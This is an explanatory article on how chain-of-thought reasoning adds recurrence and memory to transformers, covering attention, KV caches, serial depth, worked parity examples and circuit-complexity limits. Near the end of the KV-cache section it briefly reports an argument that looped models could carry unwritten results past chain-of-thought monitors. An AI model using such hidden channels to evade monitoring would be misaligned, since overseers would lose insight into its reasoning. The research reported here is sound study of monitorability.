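# Chain-of-thought as external memory and recurrence: what it provably adds to transformers and where it fails

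## How a transformer writes text, and what chain-of-thought prompting is

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes, and then reads back, before it gives its answer. A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and it writes text by repeating that prediction. When asked for a long sum, it can give the total immediately, which is called a direct answer, or it can write out the partial results first. Writing out the steps gives far better answers on many problems, and since late 2024 AI companies have trained their leading models to do this without being asked.

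Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Before then, the leading networks for text mostly relied on recurrence, which means feeding a computation's output back in as its next input. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries a running state from each word to the next. The transformer dropped this recurrence, so much of its computation can run in parallel, and the translation models in the 2017 paper trained significantly faster than competing models. A chain of thought brings back a form of recurrence, because the text the model writes becomes input for its later steps.

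### From text to the next token

Before a transformer processes text, a program splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. How the text is split can matter. *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021), an early study of arithmetic in language models, put a space between the digits of every number so that each digit became its own token. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

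These vectors pass through a stack of layers in order, and each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one. The number of layers is fixed for each model. A current DeepSeek model has 40, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

Each layer does two things. The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens, and Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, set out the standard arithmetic. From the current vector at each position the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what sort of information the position has to offer, and the value is the content itself. To update position t, the layer compares its query q with the key kᵢ of every position i from the first up to t,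 which gives a score

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ)).

The output is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + … + aₜvₜ, passed through one more learned linear map. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position's value makes up most of the average. The layer's other operation, a feedforward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another.

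The sum stops at t because a mask gives every later position a weight of zero, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. This makes training efficient, because the model can predict the second word of a finished document from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all at the same time, without using the word being predicted.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

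A transformer with 40 layers runs through the same 40 layers in each forward pass, whether the question is the capital of France or the last digit of a long calculation. The serial depth of a pass, meaning the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result, is set by the network's design, however hard the problem is. Nye and colleagues blamed this for the poor arithmetic of the models of their day, which had to produce the whole answer in one pass and could not use more computation on harder cases.

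### The loop, the context window and the KV cache

The model writes text one token at a time. It predicts a token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. As Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* points out, the parallelism that makes training fast is little help here, because the later words do not exist yet.

Without caching, the loop would recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens on every pass, even though they do not change. The system therefore stores them in a KV cache (for "key" and "value"). Generation then has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, each pass handles only the newest token. The model computes that token's query, key and value in every layer, adds the key and value to the cache, and attends over everything in it. The cache saves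 computation but adds no information, since the model could in principle rebuild it from the tokens alone.

The cache's memory use grows by the same amount with every token. Laus and colleagues describe the cache as the main use of memory when running a model on long inputs. The main part of the cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* takes 890 bytes per token, or a little under a gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, or roughly 390 gigabytes for a million tokens.

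A model's context window is the stretch of tokens it can read at one time. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens it to a "working memory" and notes that it includes the response the model is writing, so a long chain of thought helps fill the window. Windows have grown a great deal. In the programming experiments of Nye and colleagues, the model had a window of 1,024 tokens and could write at most 512, and the team could report results on only 212 of 500 test problems because the written steps for the others would not fit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a window of up to a million tokens. However, Anthropic's guide warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

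### One problem, two prompts

A prompt is the text that the user supplies. Chain-of-thought prompting means wording the prompt so that the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

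In the ordinary version, the prompt first shows a similar problem about tennis balls with only its answer, 11. The model follows this pattern and gives only an answer to the apple problem, 27, which is wrong. In the other version, the tennis-ball example includes its working (two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model imitates this and writes that 23 − 20 = 3, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9.

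The network's weights and the question about the apples are the same in both cases, but the worked version has more passes between the question and the answer, and more text for the model to use by the end. When the model answers directly, it has to produce the answer in the passes that write "27". In the worked version, one pass adds the 3 to the text, and a later pass that needs it can retrieve it by attention.

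### How the technique developed, 2021–2022

Chain-of-thought prompting was developed in a few papers whose models are long out of date. Their scores are useful now mainly for comparing the same model with and without the written reasoning steps.

Nye and colleagues' method, which they called a scratchpad, came first. They trained transformers to write out the steps of a calculation, between markers, before the result. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries nothing, and the model then writes 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models above a certain size could add with the scratchpad. Models trained on the bare answers failed even with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), the largest size tested. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, models without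 a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one did better the larger they were.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. In evaluating short polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a 137-billion-parameter model with four worked examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model trained specifically for the task. When models had only 374 problems from which to learn to predict the output of real Python programs, the one that wrote out the execution line by line got 5% right, compared with 10% for direct prediction. The scratchpad needed more training data to outperform direct prediction.

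The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scratchpads, which keep intermediate results in an organised workspace, from chains of thought, which only mention them along the way. The formats differ, but in both cases the results are tokens in the context window that attention accesses in the same way, so the term "chain of thought" can cover both.

Wei and colleagues, at Google, showed that a large model needed only eight worked examples in the prompt, and no special training. Their main test was GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had introduced it because the largest models of the time did badly on such problems. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by two families of models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The GPT-3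 sizes are those Wei and colleagues presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the scores of the largest models and did not help the small ones, which wrote fluent but illogical chains. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, although by their own figures the method already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. The effect also depended on the difficulty of the problem. On arithmetic problems that take a single operation, the largest GPT-3 model scored slightly lower with chain-of-thought prompting (88.8%) than without it (90.9%).

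The wording of the examples could also matter a good deal. In one toy task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. It scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two members of the team could not write examples that got the model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third member's examples it did so perfectly.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples from the prompt. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the question and the model's text back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Accuracy when the model answers directly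 can depend heavily on the phrase that asks for the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, changing that phrase moved the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3%. The GSM8K gain appeared with both phrasings. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

### Reasoning models

In all of this work, the user prompts the steps from a model that nobody had trained to produce them on its own. Most people now encounter chains of thought through reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long trace, the whole sequence of intermediate tokens for a problem, before answering. OpenAI's o1 popularized these models in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) followed with a published recipe.

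The recipe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains how this works for mathematics and code. A program checks the final answer, using a symbolic maths checker or by running tests on the code, and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model also gets a reward for following the required format. The content of the trace is not rewarded directly. DeepSeek tried using it as a training signal and found that it did not help. Rewarding outcomes was enough for the model to start writing out its steps, rechecking them and correcting itself.

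A rule like this favours whatever trace tends to come before a right answer, whether or not people can read it easily. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to follow and mixed languages, mostly English and Chinese. For R1, the company started with a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning and used part of the later training to teach the model to keep to one language.

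Users can now adjust the length of the trace. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and its GPT-6.2 Astra does not support "none". OpenAI says a trace usually contains between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens. Users do not see these tokens but pay for them as output, and the tokens take up room in the context window. Anthropic's Claude apps have a similar menu, with levels from low to max.

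Wording still has some effect, but much less than in 2022, when a sentence in the prompt could make a model write out its steps. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to write a trace, and a phrase in the prompt can make one more or less likely. The phrase is a secondary control, to use after the effort setting. In the company's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from writing a trace at medium effort or above.

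### What the steps add, and when they fail

Researchers study which problems a transformer can solve only with written steps, and how many steps those problems take. They also study when the steps fail, either because they lead to a wrong answer or because they have little to do with how the model reached a right one.

The evidence on reasoning models since 2024 is mixed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in these models on surprisingly simple tasks, and soon afterwards such models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 one of them solved a well-known open research problem in mathematics. Longer reasoning traces do not help every model. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on large business data tasks, the GPT-6 and Claude models scored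 higher at every increase in effort, while Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 21.1 at low effort to 26.3 at medium and then dropped to 24.4 at high.

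## How a written token acts as recurrence and as memory

A token in a chain of thought acts as recurrence by carrying a result from the top layer of one forward pass to the first layer of the next, which lets the model perform more operations one after another. It also acts as memory because it stays in the context window, where the model can still read it through attention many passes later.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they work on a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word, so they have to write down anything they will need later.

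### Serial depth: 80 layers or 80,000

The serial depth of a calculation can be far smaller than its total number of operations. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a serial depth of ten, because a machine with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) formally define the serial depth of a neural network in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and measure the longest path from an input to an output. The network's serial depth is the length of this path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and is not vastly larger than the network. Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible answer would count as a shallow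 circuit.

In one forward pass of a transformer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each such step also moves up a layer. A path can therefore cross any number of tokens and still go through each layer only once. In a recurrent network, each layer also passes a state to itself at the next token, so a path through L layers and T tokens can be about L + T steps long.

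Each token a transformer writes becomes input to its next pass, so writing tokens lengthens the longest path of computation. A model with L = 80 layers that answers directly has a longest path of 80 layers. If it first writes T = 1,000 tokens, the longest path is about 1,000 × 80 = 80,000 layers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that the network's "effective depth" grows in proportion to the length of the written solution, while its size stays the same. A model reaches the full 80,000 only if every token depends on the one before through the whole stack, and a routine word in the middle of a sentence hardly needs that.

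A layer is also many operations deep. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a close variant of the same measure and estimate the depth of a standard transformer's forward pass as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the internal vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, vectors of 4,000 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens, this gives 80 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 6,000 operations in sequence. Lengthening the text to a million tokens raises it only to 6,800, because the text length enters through a logarithm. Writing 1,000 tokens multiplies the total by about 1,000.

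Developers have mostly added serial computation in this second way. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that no open-weight model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Running parity, token by token

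The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One way to find it is to keep a running parity that starts at 0, adds each bit in turn, and goes back to 0 whenever the sum reaches 2. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to write out these running values, which makes it possible to see what each pass does.

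Suppose the input bits 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 are at positions 1 to 8. An end-of-input marker is at position 9, and the model writes the eight running values at positions 10 to 17.

| Pass | Newest token, read at the bottom | Bit fetched by attention | Computation | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end marker (counts as 0) | 1st bit: 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2nd bit: 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3rd bit: 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
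| 4 | 0 | 4th bit: 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5th bit: 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6th bit: 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7th bit: 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8th bit: 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |

The string has five ones, so the final 1 is correct.

Two layers are enough for each pass. In pass 4, the newest token is the third running value, a 0 at position 12. It is the input at the current position, so the model does not have to search for it. The first layer's attention finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 9. The first feedforward network computes 12 − 9 + 1 = 4, the position of the bit to fetch. The second layer's attention retrieves that bit, a 1. The second feedforward network adds 0 and 1, and the model writes 1.

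Each pass is easy because it combines two bits, which gives only four possible cases. The procedure is serial because each value after the first depends on the one before it. Over eight passes, the two-layer model runs 16 layers in sequence.

Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer models on strings of up to 32 bits and found this pattern, which they called an iteration head, in the attention weights. The weights hardly varied with the values of the bits. They also took a model that had learned only to copy its input, retrained only its second feedforward network, and got 100% accuracy on parity. The attention layers had learned to fetch the next item regardless of what the model then computed from it.

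A model can also compute parity without a serial method, by counting all the ones at once and checking whether the total is even. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) reports that a single-layer transformer can learn parity without written steps. Parity illustrates the mechanism, but harder problems are needed to show that a model depends on it.

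Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, used problems of that kind, including one where the model tracks a series of rearrangements of five objects and the order of the rearrangements matters. To test whether the model used its written states, they trained it on sequences built from only some of the possible rearrangements and tested it on sequences built from all of them, with the same set of possible states in both. A model that had learned a shortcut from the input alone should have failed, but the transformer with written steps scored perfectly. The feedforward networks in its last few layers did most of the computation that turned the old state and the next input into the new state.

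*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses the same division of labour to prove that a transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer reads the previous state from the newest token, uses attention to fetch the next symbol, and writes the new state as a token.

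### Looking back further than the last token

In the parity example, no pass needs a running value older than the last one. Other calculations do. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, and 42 comes from

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A pass that computes 42 has to find five earlier results in the text, so here the model relies on the trace as memory.

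Experiments on multiplying long numbers and on dynamic programming (which builds an answer from a table of answers to smaller problems) suggest that models store results this way. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), models kept most of their ability when the trace held only the tokens that stored intermediate results. When the experimenters replaced a stored value at random, the later steps and the final answer changed to match. Models failed badly when a single token had to stand for too much computation.

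A model can have memory without recurrence. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) describes tests of Jev, a model that chooses among options in a single pass, on logs of up to 20,000 tokens. Jev's attention could find every entry, but the single pass did not reliably combine them. Jev correctly answered every question about a single update to a user's record. When asked for the user's current state, which depends on all the updates together, it began to make mistakes with only two updates, and with 16 its accuracy was between 53% and 80%. In 134 of its 145 wrong answers, it gave an earlier state of the same user.

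Feng and colleagues studied written solutions to arithmetic problems in which each line carries out one operation and copies down the rest of the expression. They proved that a transformer with five layers can write such solutions for expressions of any length, and that a recurrent network of fixed size cannot. Like the transformer, the recurrent network feeds each token back in as input, so it has plenty of sequential computation. But a long enough expression will not fit in its fixed-size state, whereas the transformer can look back at the previous line.

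### How much one token can carry

Recurrence through text carries little information per token. If a model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The internal vector that produced the token might have 4,000 numbers, commonly stored in 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits in total. Writing out the whole vector would take nearly 3,800 tokens.

The two figures are not quite comparable. Much of the vector may be noise or repetition, so 64,000 overstates its useful content. The 17 bits are a maximum, because a token that the earlier text already makes 90% likely conveys only about 0.15 bits. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) describes chain of thought as an approximation of the recurrence that the transformer left out. One reason to call it an approximation is that a token carries so few bits, while a recurrent network passes its whole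 state to the next step.

Whether 17 bits is enough depends on the problem. Running parity needs one bit, but a running total that can reach ten million needs about 23, so the model has to spread it over at least two tokens. For a larger state, the model has to write many tokens for each update, or leave part of the state unwritten and recompute it later.

### Why only the token goes back to the bottom

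Besides its tokens, the model keeps a KV cache, which includes the results of computation that never appeared in the text. Later passes can read these results without recomputing them. The person at the whiteboard has no equivalent, since they forget unwritten thoughts after ten seconds.

However, a later pass can use a cached state only in the layers above the one that produced it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such states "depth-frozen". The top layer's output never enters the cache, because there is no higher layer to read it. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had already identified this restriction and noted that it has little point during generation, because the model has already computed the higher layers for all earlier tokens.

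Suppose one pass through the 80-layer model computes an intermediate result at layer 60 and does not write it as a token. A later pass can read the result only from layer 61 upward, which leaves 20 layers to use it. If that pass combines the result with another fact and finishes at layer 75, the next pass to build on the new result has five layers left. However many passes take part, the sequential computation never exceeds 80 layers. If the model instead writes the intermediate result as a token, the next pass reads it at layer 1 and can use all 80 layers.

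Back-patching experiments, which copy internal vectors from deep layers back into shallow ones, give some evidence that this restriction matters. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that back-patching improves answers to questions that need several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of a film's director. The usual explanation is that the model identifies the director too late to look up the birthplace in the remaining layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* suggests another explanation, that the deep vectors make the model more likely to recall the later facts. In both explanations, the deep results become more useful once the lower layers can process them.

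Wang and colleagues built a model that returns the top layer's vector to the bottom along with the token. This widens the channel but leaves the longest path at about T × L layers. The restriction may also not hold for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times per token. In the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) argues that if the loops share one cache, unwritten results could reach earlier layers without passing through a token.

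### Is the trace a tape?

Many researchers compare the trace to the tape of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a small set of internal states, an endless strip of cells, and a head that reads one cell, writes in it and moves one cell left or right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer lacks the rewritable memory that a Turing machine needs, and that writing intermediate tokens works around this lack. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step. However, the trace stores information differently from both a tape and the state of a recurrent network.

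| | Written trace | Recurrent network's state | Turing machine's tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | grows with each token, up to the context window | fixed | unlimited |
| Changing a value | the model adds a new one and the old one stays | each step overwrites the state | the head overwrites the cell |
| Finding a value | attention over all earlier tokens | no search, as the next step receives the whole state | the head moves one cell at a time |

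The trace is better than a tape for lookups, since attention can reach any earlier token in one step while a tape head might have to cross thousands of cells. It is worse for updates, because the old value stays in the trace and attention can retrieve it instead of the new one. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this by recording each change as a token and always looking up the latest change to a cell, but trained models do not always retrieve the latest one.

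Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 named items and asked for the last value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item, and telling the models to ignore old values helped very little. Accuracy fell much more slowly for the largest models than for the small ones.

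The arithmetic of attention helps explain this. If the current value has a score of 2 and five old values have a score of 1 each, the current value gets the largest single weight, but only about 35% of the total. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found signs of this inside trained models. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrongly answered with an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal vector still assigned the current value an average probability of about 85%. The model still had the right value available, but its attention had shifted toward the old ones.

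Stronger models can handle more updates. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o answered with an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues used logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds among 16 slots, and asked what was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failures were responses that hit the length limit. Both models, which newer versions have since replaced, got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents. This test combines two difficulties, ignoring old values and following a long series of dependent moves. The updates were in the prompt rather than the model's own trace, but attention reads both the same way.

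The trace can also be correct but incomplete. For example, a program could compute two Catalan numbers in each pass and write down only the second. Levy and colleagues use cases like this to argue that the written steps need to hold only what the next pass requires, so a reader cannot assume they record the whole computation.

A fixed rule determines a Turing machine's next move from its internal state and the symbol under the head, so the machine cannot disregard what it reads. A transformer has no rule that forces it to use what it has written. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which models a language model as a machine with several tapes, notes that the written steps may be wrong and that later passes may not use them.

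## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a direct answer. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware problems require, makes this limit precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, most of which come from comparing a transformer with a circuit. These results concern expressiveness, meaning what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting.

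### Circuits and complexity classes

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path, like the serial depth of a network.

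A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the circuit classes below, size may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and a simple rule must generate the family.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Does a string of bits contain two 1s in a row? |
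| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | Does the string have an odd number of 1s (parity)? |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n, with gates that take at most two inputs | Where do five objects end up after a long series of rearrangements? |
| L | a computer whose working memory grows only as log n | If every node of a network has one arrow leading out, do the arrows lead from A to B? |
| NL | the same computer, which may also guess, and succeeds if some series of guesses works | Do the arrows lead from A to B if a node can have several (directed connectivity)? |
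| P | a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in n | Do some facts, and rules such as "if A and B, then C", lead to a given conclusion? |

To find two 1s in a row, a circuit needs one AND gate for each pair of neighbouring bits and one OR gate that reads all the AND gates' outputs, so its depth is two for any string length. Parity requires counting, which majority gates make possible. A majority gate that also receives some fixed 0s or 1s can test whether at least k of the bits are 1, for any chosen k. A TC0 circuit runs this test for every k at once, works out the exact count, and outputs 1 if the count is odd.

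Two successive rearrangements of five objects are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a circuit can combine a long series in pairs, the same way 1,024 numbers can be added in ten rounds. Following arrows through a graph where each node has one arrow takes very little memory, because a program has to store only the current node and the number of steps taken, about 40 bits for a million nodes. When nodes have several arrows, no known method uses so little memory unless the program can guess the right arrow each time.

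Each class contains the ones above it in the table:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

The first inclusion is provably strict. In 1984 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser published a proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. One way to see this is to set most of the input bits at random. A single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate and a single 1 fixes the output of an OR gate, so the circuit simplifies layer by layer until its output hardly depends on the bits that are still free, whereas parity still changes whenever any one of them flips. Nobody has proved that any of the other four inclusions is strict, so TC0 could in principle equal P.

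### Why one pass stays inside TC0

The usual theoretical model is a transformer with logarithmic precision, which represents each number with a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to store a position in the text or a count of tokens.

A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute a function of so few bits by storing a complete table of its values. With 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, and two ten-bit numbers have about a million possible combinations, or n². The circuit uses an AND gate to recognise each combination and OR gates to produce the output bits. Tables like this can multiply two numbers, divide them or take an exponential.

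The weighted average in attention is harder because it sums contributions from all n positions, and no table of polynomial size could list every combination of them. Majority gates can do this step because they can count the 1s in each binary column of a long sum and add n numbers in constant depth.

In the proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, one small circuit (a "gadget") computes the score for each pair of positions, another turns the scores into weights, a third adds the weighted values, and a fourth carries out the feedforward network. Each gadget has constant depth, so one layer does too. The layers' circuits run one after another, so their depths add. If a layer needs a depth of 50, a model with 80 layers needs 4,000, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or a million, though the longer prompt needs a far wider circuit. The estimate by Sheffield and colleagues rose slightly with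 the length of the text because they counted operations with two inputs each, whereas a majority gate reads all its inputs at once.

The theorem covers transformers in which each position can read every other. The limit also applies to transformers that generate text, because they mask later positions and so each position has less input to read.

Better training cannot remove this limit, because the proof holds for every setting of the weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that learn to internalise a chain of thought, since they too answer in one pass at test time. It also covers diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text and revise it over several rounds. These rounds can replace a chain of thought only if their number grows with the input.

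### How precision and attention change the limit

The result depends on how many bits each number has and on how attention weights the positions in the input. Softmax attention, the standard kind, spreads its weight over all positions. Theorists also study simplified versions that put all the weight on the position with the highest score, or split it evenly among the positions that tie for the highest score.

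| Attention | Bits per number | One pass stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| a single highest-scoring position | any | AC0 |
| softmax, or the average of tied positions | constant | AC0 |
| softmax, or the average of tied positions | proportional to log n | TC0 |

A layer that copies from a single position does not add up a long list, so its circuit needs no majority gates. Constant precision has much the same effect, because the model cannot spread its attention evenly over a growing text. With eight binary places, for example, an attention weight of 1/1,000 rounds to zero. A transformer with either restriction provably cannot compute parity for inputs of every length in one pass. A transformer that spreads its attention and has logarithmic precision can count, which fits the finding that a single-layer transformer can learn parity without written steps.

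Unlimited precision would make transformers significantly more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic. Real models use a fixed number of bits, commonly 16, so strictly the constant-precision row applies to them. However, log₂ of a million is only about 20, so logarithmic precision is a reasonable description at current context lengths.

The bound is also tight for transformers with logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues proved that these transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their internal vectors may grow polynomially with the input.

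### What lies out of reach, and on what condition

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. A TC0 solution to one complete problem would therefore put the whole class in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal use this to state what a transformer cannot do without intermediate steps. Simulating automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states like the five-object puzzle, is NC1-complete, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do it for all input lengths unless TC0 = NC1. Directed connectivity is NL-complete, so such a transformer cannot solve it for all input lengths unless TC0 = NL. Reasoning with if-then rules (Horn-clause satisfiability) is P-complete, so the same limit holds unless TC0 = P.

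Theorists believe that none of these equalities holds, but they have no proof. Since transformers with long enough vectors can solve everything in TC0, proving that none of them can simulate automata would also prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. Some limits can be proved without assuming that these classes differ, notably for models whose vectors are too short to carry all the relevant information through the pass.

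### Whether the results of autumn 2026 settle the condition

Since Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of August 2026, AI systems have proved many long-open results in complexity theory, but none of the major ones separates TC0 from the classes above it.

Several are equalities. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists a proof from October that L = RL = BPL, which means random choices don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve more problems. In November, Hoza (2026) proved in *NL = UL* that the guessing computers of NL can solve the same problems even if at most one series of guesses may succeed.

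In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are counterparts of P and NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits, so the corresponding separation for bits does not follow. The proof also does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes. Another result from that month shows that ordinary circuits whose gates have two inputs need a number of gates that grows faster than the length of a list to test whether its items are all different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the checking project Go Check Yourself, derives this from a bound in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication. Separating P from TC0 would require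 a far stronger result, a problem in P that constant-depth majority circuits of any polynomial size cannot solve.

Whether P equals NP was still unresolved in early December, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An answer might not help here, because TC0 could equal P even if NP were larger than both.

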